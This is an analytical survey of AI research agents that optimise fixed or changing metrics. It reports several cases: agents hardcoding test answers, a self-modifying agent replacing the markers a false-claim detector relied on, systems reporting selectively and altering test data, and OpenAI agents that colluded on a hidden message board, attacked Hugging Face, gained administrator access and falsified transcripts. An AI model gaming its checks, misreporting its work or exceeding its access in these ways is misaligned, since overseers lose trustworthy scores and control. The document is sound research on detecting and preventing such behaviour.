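William Gillis thinks this kind of problem rules out some of the AIs that people fear most. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, as described in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), Gillis grants that the space of possible minds is very large, but objects that a mind can be possible without being stable or at all likely.

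His argument begins with people, most of whom get through ontological crises surprisingly well. He thinks this is because they don't have a single, consistent utility function. The person who makes coffee in the morning has somewhat different priorities from the person who walks around campus in the evening. When a discovery upsets someone's picture of the world, many of these partial selves work on it in different moods and contexts. Some cope better than others, and the selves later merge. People also imagine how others see things and absorb some of those perspectives. These processes make people resilient but also let their values drift.

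Gillis argues that if an agent can survive an ontological crisis only by rewriting its own utility function, then any mind capable of radical science must be open to value drift. An AI would need such science to become powerful very quickly, for example to solve protein folding or model human minds, so it couldn't stay devoted to making paperclips. An AI rigid enough to keep that goal would be bad at radical inquiry, and people would probably notice it and stop it in time. Gillis admits that this may not be very reassuring, since an AI could drift to some other alien goal and still be dangerous.

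The best reply is that radical inquiry can work differently from the way it does in people. AIXI's goal concerns only its inputs, and it can adopt any computable theory of them without changing that goal, so radical inquiry doesn't logically require goal drift. An agent with a goal about the world could state that goal in an everyday model and use physics only for predictions, much as Dai thinks people do. Its concept of a paperclip would then survive a revolution in physics as easily as people's concept of an apple did. Protein folding has also turned out to be a poor example, because DeepMind's AlphaFold, which its developers trained on a fixed objective, learned to predict protein structures accurately by 2020.

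An agent that wants to preserve its goal can still accept some risk of drift. Suppose it expects a value of 6 if it doesn't pursue some new line of research. If it does, it expects 8 if its goal survives and 1 if the change of ontology scrambles the goal. By its present goal, the research is worthwhile as long as the chance of scrambling is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. If the chance is higher, the agent has a reason to work out how to translate its goal into the new ontology first.

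Gillis's argument is more convincing where the old goal doesn't determine the new one. A diamond maximizer that learns about isotopes has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, and no theorem about goal preservation determines which answer preserves the goal. Its values may therefore shift even if it tries to keep them fixed. But that shift would come from a gap in the original goal, which is no reason to think that all such agents would move toward the same values, as Gillis suspects they might. A paperclip maximizer might have to decide whether simulated paperclips count, and it could be dangerous either way.

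## Automated machine-learning research with a locked metric

The chess agent in Everitt and colleagues' model could overwrite its own utility function. In 2026, many engineers who let AI agents run machine-learning experiments tried to prevent this by locking the metric. The agent may rewrite the program it is improving, but only people may revise the metric. The metric stays fixed during a run, though people often revise it between runs when the agent's results reveal flaws in it.

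### One script to edit and one number to lower

The best-known system of this kind is AutoResearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. As Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, explains, only three files matter. One prepares the data and contains the evaluation code, and the agent must leave it alone. Another is a script that defines a small language model and trains it, and the agent may change anything in it. The last contains instructions in plain English, which a person writes and edits. The agent then repeats these steps:

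1. It edits the training script, for example by changing the learning rate or the number of layers.
2. It trains the model for five minutes on a single graphics processor.
3. It runs the evaluation code, which scores the model on text it has not trained on.
4. It keeps the edit if the score improved and discards it otherwise.

The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is validation bits per byte, and lower is better. Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe the calculation in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*. The code sums −ln p over the tokens of the validation text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. It then divides the sum by the text's length in bytes, and by ln 2 to convert to bits. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes scores comparable between models that split text differently. The agent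 keeps an edit Δ to the current script P only if it lowers the score L, that is, if L(P + Δ) < L(P).

Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces an early chart of 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. One successful edit halved the amount of text the model processed before each update, so it could make more updates in five minutes. Whether such an edit helps depends on the speed of the machine, and Karpathy warns that people with different hardware can't compare their results. Shen and colleagues cut the validation text from about 21 million tokens to 5 million to suit a smaller processor, so their score comes from a different test than Karpathy's, although it has the same name.

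### Book clusters that scored well and were useless

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon ran this kind of loop on two parts of a book recommendation system, for twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments. One part recommends books similar to a given one. Its metric, Recall@6, measures how often the six closest matches include the customer's next purchase. Engineers had reached 3.79 percent after four weeks of work. The agents reached 6.90 percent on the best of 11 test dates and 6.18 percent on average.

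The other part gives each book a series of codes, a little like a library shelf mark. Books with the same first code belong to one broad cluster, and those that also share a second code belong to a narrower one. The metric was weighted coherence:

WC = 0.5 × L₁ + 0.3 × L₂ + 0.2 × L₃

L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the average similarities between books in the same cluster at the first, second and third levels. The model has an embedding (a list of numbers) for each book, and the similarity of two books is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The top level gets half the weight because customers see it most often. A random grouping scored 0.26, and a model that engineers had tuned by hand for two or three days scored 0.348.

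The agent found that it could raise this score by enlarging the codebook, the set of codes available at each level. With more codes, each cluster is smaller and its books are more alike. For 5 million books, 64 codes at each of three levels would give 64³ or 262,144 possible combinations, about one for every 19 books. With 512 codes at each level, there would be 134 million combinations, about 27 for every book, so most clusters at the deepest level would contain a single book or none. This is roughly what happened at Amazon, where the deep levels broke up into single books and the hierarchy became useless for browsing.

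Chandran and colleagues responded by constraining a setting called n_levels (judging by its name, the number of levels) and adding a metric for how usable the clusters were. They now had three criteria: weighted coherence, genre purity (whether a cluster's books belong to the same genre) and median cluster size. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, the agent never met all three at once. The researchers concluded that the conflict between the criteria was inherent in the problem and designed a processing step outside the model to deal with it.

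That conclusion is plausible, but the count of 150 experiments overstates how thoroughly the agent searched. Only about 65 percent were productive. The agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although it had been told in its instructions that this failed and that it should not try again.

### Why the agent never objected

Chandran and colleagues call this problem metric fixation. The agent improves the score it is given without ever checking whether the score is the right one, the targets are achievable, or the trade-offs are reasonable. They write that it treats the metric "as ground truth, not as a design choice". Reporting more metrics, explaining in the instructions why each one mattered, and having a person inspect the results between runs all helped, but none of these made the agent evaluate the metric itself. Chandran and colleagues consider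 it an open problem whether current language models can do so.

The lock is part of the explanation, as they acknowledge. The agent could change how the model trained but not how anyone evaluated it, so it could not have acted on any doubts about weighted coherence. In the other system, an agent did notice a problem that nobody had mentioned. The purchase data covered only about 17 percent of the catalog, and the engineers' version had left out the remaining books. While working on something else, the agent added a way to place the missing books using their descriptions, which made 5.8 times as many books available. It could see the gap because its instructions included statistics about the data. A similar summary of cluster sizes might have helped with the codebooks, although an agent that sees a problem still needs a reason to give up a higher score.

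Chandran and colleagues also say that the first system could not show metric fixation because it had only one metric. More accurately, nobody could have detected it there. A single score can be just as wrong as a weighted one, but there is no second number to check it against. The team had not yet tested either metric against what customers did.

Locking the evaluator also prevents the agent from making useful repairs. In one run, the evaluator couldn't process a large batch of codes within its ten-minute limit, and eleven experiments in a row failed before a person stepped in. An agent that could edit the evaluator might have fixed the fault, but it could also have changed how the score was calculated.

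### Better click predictions that did not help users

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) reports a different fault at Meta, where agents worked on models that rank search suggestions. In the first campaign it describes, the metric was Click AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve for clicks, which is high when a model ranks the suggestions people click above the ones they ignore. The agent ran 64 experiments on the model that offers suggestions before a user types anything, and kept 10 changes. But higher offline scores did not reliably lead to better results with real users. The metric gave too much weight to people heading for one obvious destination, whose clicks are easy to predict.

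The team replaced the metric with

L = 0.3 × (click NE) + 0.7 × (downstream NE).

Normalized entropy (NE) is a model's average log loss in predicting what users did, divided by the log loss of a model that always predicts the average rate. Lower is better. The downstream term, which covers what people do after the click, got the larger weight because improvements in predicting it had matched online improvements more closely in earlier experiments. The starting model scored 0.3 × 0.7056 + 0.7 × 0.6421, or about 0.661. After 1,097 experiments over 31 days, the best model scored 0.639.

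In an online experiment of more than a week, the new model increased the number of searches by 0.23 percent, with a margin of error of 0.15. It also took longer to display results, which neither term of the metric measures. The gain supports the new objective, though one launch can't confirm that 0.3 and 0.7 are the right weights. The number of searches is only a proxy, since people also search more when they fail to find something. Measures of downstream engagement also improved, which makes that explanation less likely here.

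### Scores from different runs

At Meta, the share of changes the agent kept rose from 15.6 percent in the first campaign to 29.6 percent (325 of 1,097) in the second. This increase does not by itself show that the agent improved, because the criterion for keeping a change was different. In the first campaign a change had to raise Click AUPRC, and in the second it had to lower the weighted NE by at least 0.0005. The team had also reorganized the information the agent received and begun testing about seven candidates at a time. Li and colleagues warn that the comparison is not controlled.

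Even within the second campaign, the number of successes doesn't measure progress well. If all 325 changes had lowered one model's score by the minimum of 0.0005, the total improvement would have been 0.16, about seven times the actual 0.022. Part of the difference arose because the agent didn't carry every success forward. Chance probably explains some of the rest, because 0.0005 was the average difference between the repeated runs the team used to measure noise, so noise alone could exceed it.

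Amazon's scores for the book codes look easier to compare because the formula for weighted coherence and its weights never changed, but people changed other things between phases.

| Phase | What people changed | Best weighted coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | (starting point) | 0.348 |
| 1 | Nothing; the agent searched for a better architecture | 0.691 |
| 2 | Increased the data to 10 million items and added genre purity | 0.692 |
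| 3 | Switched to embeddings based only on the books' content | 0.633 |
| 4 | Switched to embeddings based on content and customer behavior | 0.735 |

The scores for phases 1 and 2 are almost equal, but in phase 2 the agent worked with a larger data set and also had to keep genres together. Chandran and colleagues attribute the drop in phase 3 partly to the purity requirement, which stopped the agent from recovering coherence with larger codebooks.

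Weighted coherence may also be unreliable for comparing the later phases, because it is an average similarity between embeddings, and people replaced the embeddings. If the metric uses the same embeddings that the model clusters, as its definition suggests, then 0.633 and 0.735 measure similarity in two different spaces. Some embeddings place all books closer together, which would raise the score of any grouping, even a random one. Scoring a random grouping in each phase would show how much of the gain came from this. Genre purity and cluster size would be safer for comparing phases, because calculating them from the clusters doesn't require the embeddings.

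These are cases of metric drift, meaning that the score being optimized, or what it measures, changes over a series of runs. Preventing the agent from editing the metric stops only the drift that the agent would cause. People revised these metrics for good reasons, since the old ones rewarded unusable clusters and easy predictions. The revisions probably preserved the objective better than a permanent metric would have. But because the metric changed, nobody can measure progress toward the objective from the list of best scores.

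When a team changes its metric, it can still compare old and new models if it keeps the old ones and scores them again. Meta's team saved each accepted change as a separate version of the code, so it could rebuild earlier models and rescore them. The old models are then the fixed reference, and the new metric has to rank them in an order that people find sensible.

### Agents that generalize and agents that maximize the metric

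Amazon's agent exploited a flaw in what the metric measured. A metric can measure the right thing and still be easy to exploit if the agent sees every case it will be scored on. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues tested this in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (July 2026), using a task from an app that helps people memorize the Quran. Given an automatic transcript of a recording, a program must identify which verses were recited, split the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that are not recitation. The score adds the error rates for these three parts, so lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.0.

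Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each made three attempts, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. They could edit the solution but not the data or the scoring program. In the first study, the score covered all 258 recordings, and the failure report listed the correct verse numbers for every mistake.

All six attempts arrived at the same general algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, when further progress would have needed special cases. Codex continued for 16 to 30 experiments and wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into each program. One program contained a garbled transcript and its answer. Codex's average score was about a tenth of Claude Code's (lower is better), but part of its lead came from memorizing the test.

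For the second study, the researchers gave the agents 151 recordings and kept 107 for a final test. They also removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the hidden test, and isolated each attempt from the others. (One agent had read another's unfinished work through a shared code history.)

| Average score (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, recordings the agent was scored on | 0.078 | 0.007 |
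| Study 2, recordings the agent was scored on | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Study 2, hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Study 2, hidden recordings, without the rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex's programs no longer contained hardcoded verse numbers. Its average on the hidden recordings is high because one attempt accepted a recording that was not recitation. The hidden set included only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to that attempt's score. On the other two tasks, Codex did better than Claude Code, contrary to what the researchers had expected after the first study. Codex's extra experiments had produced some tuning that didn't carry over, but they hadn't made the underlying algorithm worse.

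Askarbekuly and colleagues call the two patterns "generalizer" and "metric-maximizer", and stress that the names describe these programs, not lasting traits of the agents. Three attempts per agent on one task aren't enough to establish lasting traits. The second study also changed four things at once, so it doesn't show which change stopped the memorizing.

The study also complicates Amazon's diagnosis. Both agents independently reported that one recording seemed to be mislabeled, and declined to fit their programs to it. People checked and confirmed the error. So an agent can question part of its evaluation, at least when it explains why it is stopping and somebody reads the explanation. But a wrong label is easier to spot than a wrong objective, because the transcript and the text of the Quran are enough to reveal it.

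The researchers corrected the label only after both studies and reported which version of the data each score used, so readers can allow for the change. Feeding in the official answers gave a score of about 0.008 with the old label and gives exactly 0 with the new one.

### Development and held-out evaluators

A common safeguard is to use two evaluators. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a development evaluator, whose scores the agent may use freely during its search, and a held-out evaluator, which applies the same objective to different data. The aim is to find the candidate with the best held-out score without using that score to decide what to try.

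Jin and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, show why it is useful to keep held-out tasks separate from development tasks. Claude Code improved a program from 21 to 27 correct out of 36 development tasks, but only from 37 to 38 out of 53 held-out tasks. Their own system, Arbor, reached 26 on the development tasks and 41 on the held-out ones. Choosing by development score would have picked Claude Code's program, which did worse on the held-out tasks. The margins are small, at one development task and three held-out tasks.

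Arbor also uses the held-out score during its run. It checks this score for each promising candidate and adopts the candidate only if it beats the current best. Keeping the best score across up to 20 such checks favors lucky candidates as well as good ones, and the reported result comes from the same held-out tasks.

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using three sets of tests. The agent sees only its own metric. An audit runs every ten experiments and can undo recent changes if they improve the metric much more than the audit score. The third set is blind, so nothing in the loop reads it, and the researchers score it once at the end. After 300 experiments without the audit on each of four language tasks, the agent's metric had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as the audit score. In the pretraining task, for example, the loss fell by 0.142 on the agent's metric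 and by 0.058 on the audit.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found almost the opposite. Their agents ran up to several hundred experiments on each of eight datasets, and their validation scores stayed close to their held-out scores throughout. The results probably differ because Bertran and colleagues held out more examples of the same kind, while He and colleagues used different benchmarks. For instance, a model that an agent had improved on school math problems was audited partly on science questions. The difference between math and science explains some of the shortfall He and colleagues found. It can't explain all of it, because changes picked at random carried over much better to the same audits, keeping about 78 percent of their (much smaller) gains.

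Bertran and colleagues also limited what the agent could learn from the validation data. After each experiment, it found out only whether it had beaten its previous best. The fewer answers of this kind an agent receives, the less it can adapt to the particular examples. With n validation examples, at most T experiments and a chance δ of error, the validation score of the j-th improvement is within

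√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

of the true score, where N is the number of ways the first j improvements could have been spread over the T experiments. For 5,000 examples, 50 experiments and seven improvements, this gives 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. The agents did as well with these one-bit answers as with full scores. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models scored over 10 percent better on validation data than on held-out data.

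A held-out evaluator can detect memorized answers and lucky choices, but not a fault in the objective, because both evaluators apply the same objective. Larger codebooks would raise weighted coherence on a new set of books just as they did on the old one. A model that predicts easy clicks well will usually do so on next week's traffic too. People found those faults by looking at the clusters or measuring what users did.

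A held-out evaluator also becomes less reliable if people keep consulting it. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes a search in which the held-out tests run only after the candidate is final, and the search never receives their results. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) calls this approach "certify-after-search". Bertran and colleagues instead limited the feedback during the search. Either approach can protect a single run. But if engineers read the final result and then rewrite the agent's instructions or its metric, the next run starts with information from the held-out data. After 15 such runs, a team needs new test data even if no agent has seen the old data.

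## Research agents that alter how they are scored

Locking the scoring code, as AutoResearch does, prevents an agent from editing the formula. But a score also depends on the records the evaluator reads, the data it uses, and the results that are reported. An agent can often influence all three, and in several cases from 2025 and 2026, agents did so without permission.

### A descendant that removed the detector's markers

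Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite of its own code was useful before adopting it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice, so their system tests each rewrite on a benchmark instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model plus a program that gives it instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which creates a new agent. The system scores the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with low scores can still be picked as parents, because a change that lowers the score at first may lead to a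 better one later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks for Python software, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. These gains seem to reflect better coding rather than exploited quirks of one benchmark or model, because the best SWE-bench agent also did well on another benchmark and with another model. It scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which was not used to select it. With a newer language model, it scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0 percent for the first agent.

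The agents could change almost everything in the program around the language model, but not the model's weights, the benchmark tasks or the rules for choosing parents. Their ability to change the program mattered in a side experiment.

The model in these agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes falsely claimed to have used tools. When its input grew very long, it might write a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, though it had run none. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. To detect false claims, they had the agent's program record special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding imitations and, once it had none, up to 1 more for using tools every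 time it called the model. Its score was the average across the tasks, so the maximum was 2.

In this 150-round run, Agent 96 scored 1.67 by making honest progress. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use, which made false claims easier to detect. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claim of tool use from the output if the tool had not run. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers that the detector searched for with records in a different format, although its instructions said to leave the markers alone. The detector therefore found nothing wrong, but the model could still make false claims.

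Agent 96 removed false claims, which made its output less likely to mislead readers, while agent 114 removed only what the detector used to recognize such claims. The metric wrongly ranked agent 114 higher, and because the system favors parents with high scores, agent 114 would tend to have more descendants.

The measurement had clearly changed, but there is little sign that agent 114 had a different goal. Both agents used the same model weights, and the researchers had set them the same task. A comment in agent 114's code describes the edit as a change of format, so the model may not have foreseen the effect on its score.

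Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, because the agents cheated in this way more often when they could see the functions. Hiding the functions made them harder to exploit, but the agents could still rewrite the code that contained the markers. To lock an evaluator, engineers also have to lock whatever produces its input. If they keep every version of the code, as Zhang and colleagues did, they can at least discover such a change afterwards.

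### Choosing the test, the metric and the result

An agent can also make its work look better without changing the scoring code, by choosing what to measure and report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can carry out a research project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to decide whether a row of colored shapes satisfies a hidden rule.

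To test for misuse of metrics, they offered each system two equally reasonable ones. The first gives more weight to rows with a greater variety of shapes:

shape-weighted accuracy = Σ Cᵢ · aᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

In the shape metric, Cᵢ is the number of different shapes in row i, from 1 to 4, and aᵢ is 1 if the system classifies the row correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The color metric counts colors instead. Luo and colleagues gave wrong labels to 30 percent of the test rows that contained all four shapes, which lowered the shape metric more than the color metric. A simple program scored 68.0 percent on the shape metric and 71.5 percent on the color metric. In other runs they mislabeled rows with all four colors, and the same program scored 66.6 percent on the shape metric and 61.6 percent on the color metric. A system that reported selectively would give only the higher score.

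Each system did 40 runs, half with the shape metric listed first in the instructions. In those 20 runs, Agent Laboratory always reported only the shape metric, whether it was higher or lower than the color metric. With the color metric first, it reported both metrics in 17 runs and only the shape metric in three, and the shape metric was higher in all three. The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs. In 16, it reported neither and used another measure, such as the training loss.

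Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, which seems right because the order of the list explains most of Agent Laboratory's choices. But a system that replaces the requested metric without a good reason still changes what is being measured, so its scores can't be compared with scores on the requested metric.

Both systems showed a clearer bias in choosing among results. They run many experiments, then use a language model to judge which are most promising. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, and asked each system to choose one. The researchers then reversed the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and asked again. They repeated this ten times per project, for 200 choices in each condition.

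| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original results | Agent Laboratory, test results reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original results | The AI Scientist v2, test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

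When the test results were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the experiment with the worst training and validation results to choosing it about half the time. The reversal would have made no difference if the systems had ignored the test results. Because they used the test data to choose experiments, that data could no longer serve as a held-out evaluator.

The experiment shows that the systems favor good test results, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates their published scores. Suppose five methods are all 70 percent accurate and make independent errors. On a test of 10,000 rows, the size Luo and colleagues used, the best of the five would score about half a percentage point too high on average. On a test of 1,000 rows, it would score about 1.7 points too high. The excess also grows with the number of experiments to choose from.

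Changing the data had a much larger effect. In another set of runs, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, so that even a method that had learned the true rule could expect to score only 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded this limit in 5 of 20 runs and scored 100 percent in three of them. It had tested its method on a smaller sample of the data or on new data it had made up, and had not seen the test labels in advance. The finished papers did not always mention the change of data. Agent Laboratory also changed the data in two runs, according to its logs to speed up training or prototyping, and disclosed this in neither.

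The AI Scientist v2 also chose easy tests more often when it had information about their difficulty. Luo and colleagues asked it to pick four of 20 datasets, which they had sorted into five difficulty levels that it couldn't see. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18 percent when the list omitted those scores.

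No system in these tests received or adopted a new goal. People had given the selection step access to test results, and nobody had prevented the shortcuts that the systems took with metrics and data. This access and these shortcuts still undermined the objective, which was an accurate account of how well a method works.

### Agents that tried to learn how they were scored

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI went much further to influence a score while the company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another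 communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

The agents had found a way to produce the hidden data within hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an evaluator would also read their transcripts to check whether they had used the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to understand this evaluator rather than to steal answers. Agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 percent of those examined contained false entries, all of them small as far as the investigators could tell.

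OpenAI's version of the test lacked the second check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

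Many of these agents seem to have kept their original goal of passing the test. They tried to corrupt the measurement, but because they misunderstood how it worked, they spent days trying to satisfy a metric nobody was using.

Some agents' goals may have changed. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to look for whatever would help the group. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, which an agent interested only in its own score would avoid. This evidence is weakened by the fact that recruiters often chose agents with little of their budget left, and some volunteers believed that the evaluator would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Still, they had little to gain by volunteering, so they must have had some reason to help the others. Wijk and colleagues attribute their willingness partly to a general inclination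 to help peers. If these agents did acquire a new goal, it came from other agents' messages, not from an edit to their instructions or weights.

### Finding the step that changed the score

A score doesn't show how an agent obtained it, so somebody has to examine the work. Luo and colleagues tested how much material an automatic auditor needs. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects for each of four faults, including metric misuse and biased selection of results. Half of each set had the fault, which the researchers sometimes inserted by hand. The model was right 51 percent of the time, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74 percent of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects.

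*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, introduces HackBench, which gives newer models the harder task of finding the exact commands a research agent used to cheat. It also introduces AutoBenchmark, in which agents write tests for other agents. The paper sorts reward hacks into two groups. General hacks would work on almost any task, and include making up results, altering the grading code, training on the test data and leaving out bad outcomes. Task-specific hacks depend on how a particular task measures success. In one task, which measured how fast a language model produced text, an agent raised the speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second by returning meaningless text.

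The agent in that example exploited something the metric left out, without interfering with the measurement, much as Amazon's agent did when it raised weighted coherence with larger codebooks. Many general hacks corrupt the measurement by changing the evaluator or what it reads. In both kinds of hack, the agent is still pursuing the high score that people asked for. The difference matters mainly for detection. A monitor can treat any edit to the grading code as suspicious, but recognizing a task-specific hack requires understanding the task's purpose.

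HackBench contains 169 records of agents at work on 13 machine-learning tasks. In 41, the agents had cheated on their own. More such examples were hard to collect because agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it, and those that did used only a few kinds of hack. For the other 128, the researchers had a language model insert a hack into a real record and adjust the later output to match. Two other models checked the results, and people decided the cases where they disagreed.

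The hacks are hard to find because the records are so long. The median record has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. Li and colleagues scored each monitor on precision (the share of the commands it flagged that were hacks) and recall (the share of the hacks that it flagged). They combined the two in the F₁ score:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

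If a record contains one hack and the monitor flags it along with one innocent command, precision is 50 percent, recall is 100 percent and F₁ is 67 percent. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average F₁ of 64.9 percent, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 61.5. The other six models scored between 32.3 and 53.0. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same recall as Claude Opus 5, 68.6 percent compared with 72.6, but its precision was much lower, 54.8 percent compared with 69.7.

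If Claude Opus 5's precision and recall had been the same on every record, its F₁ would have been about 71 percent. Its average F₁ was lower, which means that it also did well on some records and badly on others, so a team couldn't assume that it would catch most of the hacks in any particular run.

These scores don't show how a monitor would perform in ordinary use. Every record in HackBench contains at least one hack, so the test can't measure how often a monitor would flag an agent that had done nothing wrong. The researchers also used GPT-5.6 Sol to pick out candidate natural examples for people to check. Any hacks it missed were left out, so the natural examples may be easier to detect than most.

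Monitors of this kind also depend on an accurate record. Agent 114 stopped producing the markers the detector needed, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out having missed other cases, since more sophisticated falsification would be harder to detect.

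## Searches that replace their own evaluator

Agent 114 changed its own measurement against instructions, but other systems are designed to revise their evaluators, because a fixed evaluator gives a search no guidance once every candidate satisfies it. EURISKO, an early example from the 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed rules that had become unproductive. More recent systems try to work with less supervision.

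### Models that judge their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) made a language model its own evaluator. They first trained Llama 2 70B on answers that people had written and on examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt, graded each one from 0 to 5, and learned to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest. The updated model graded the next round's answers, so the evaluator changed along with the model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.94 percent of comparisons before any self-grading and in 20.44 percent after two rounds. Self-grading did little for mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues expected its effect to level off.

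Other researchers found that the gains could stop or reverse. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the win rate (adjusted for answer length) of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, fell from 26.74 to 24.01 percent over successive rounds of this kind of training.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw a much worse failure. They trained a small model on school math problems and asked it whether each of its own answers was correct. The more probability it gave to "Yes", the higher its reward. Its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90, almost matching a model trained with the correct answers. But with further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer",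 which made it more likely to approve its own mistakes. Averaging the verdicts of four models didn't prevent the collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a similar case where the model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. It ended up giving nearly the same final answer whatever the question.

Frozen judges can fail too. Two of those that Rentschler and Roberts tried began to give the model misleading feedback after a while. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) reports reward hacking when a learned judge stayed frozen, and less of it when the researchers kept retraining the judge, especially on real data. Giving the judge correct answers helped most in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. Doing so for 10 percent of the problems kept accuracy stable, and even 1 percent prevented most of the damage.

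### One frozen evaluator at a time

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, combine a changing evaluator with a fixed set of correct answers. (The Red Queen, a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, has to keep running to stay in the same place.) Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, their system keeps an archive of agents that rewrite their own code. Each entry in the archive is a workspace that contains several agents. In one experiment, these are a writer of scientific papers, a reviewer of papers, and a meta-agent that edits the code of all three. The system works as follows:

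1. It makes a frozen copy of one reviewer, which will judge every writer until the next checkpoint. The period between two checkpoints is an epoch.
2. During the epoch, it either has a meta-agent edit a promising workspace to produce a new one, or tests an agent in an existing workspace. It favors workspaces whose descendants have done well.
3. At the checkpoint, it compares the current reviewer with challengers from the archive, using an anchor of papers for which it knows the human decision to accept or reject.
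4. If a challenger does better, a frozen copy of it becomes the new judge. A tie leaves the current reviewer in place.
5. After a replacement, it erases every score that depended on the old reviewer and recalculates the rankings.

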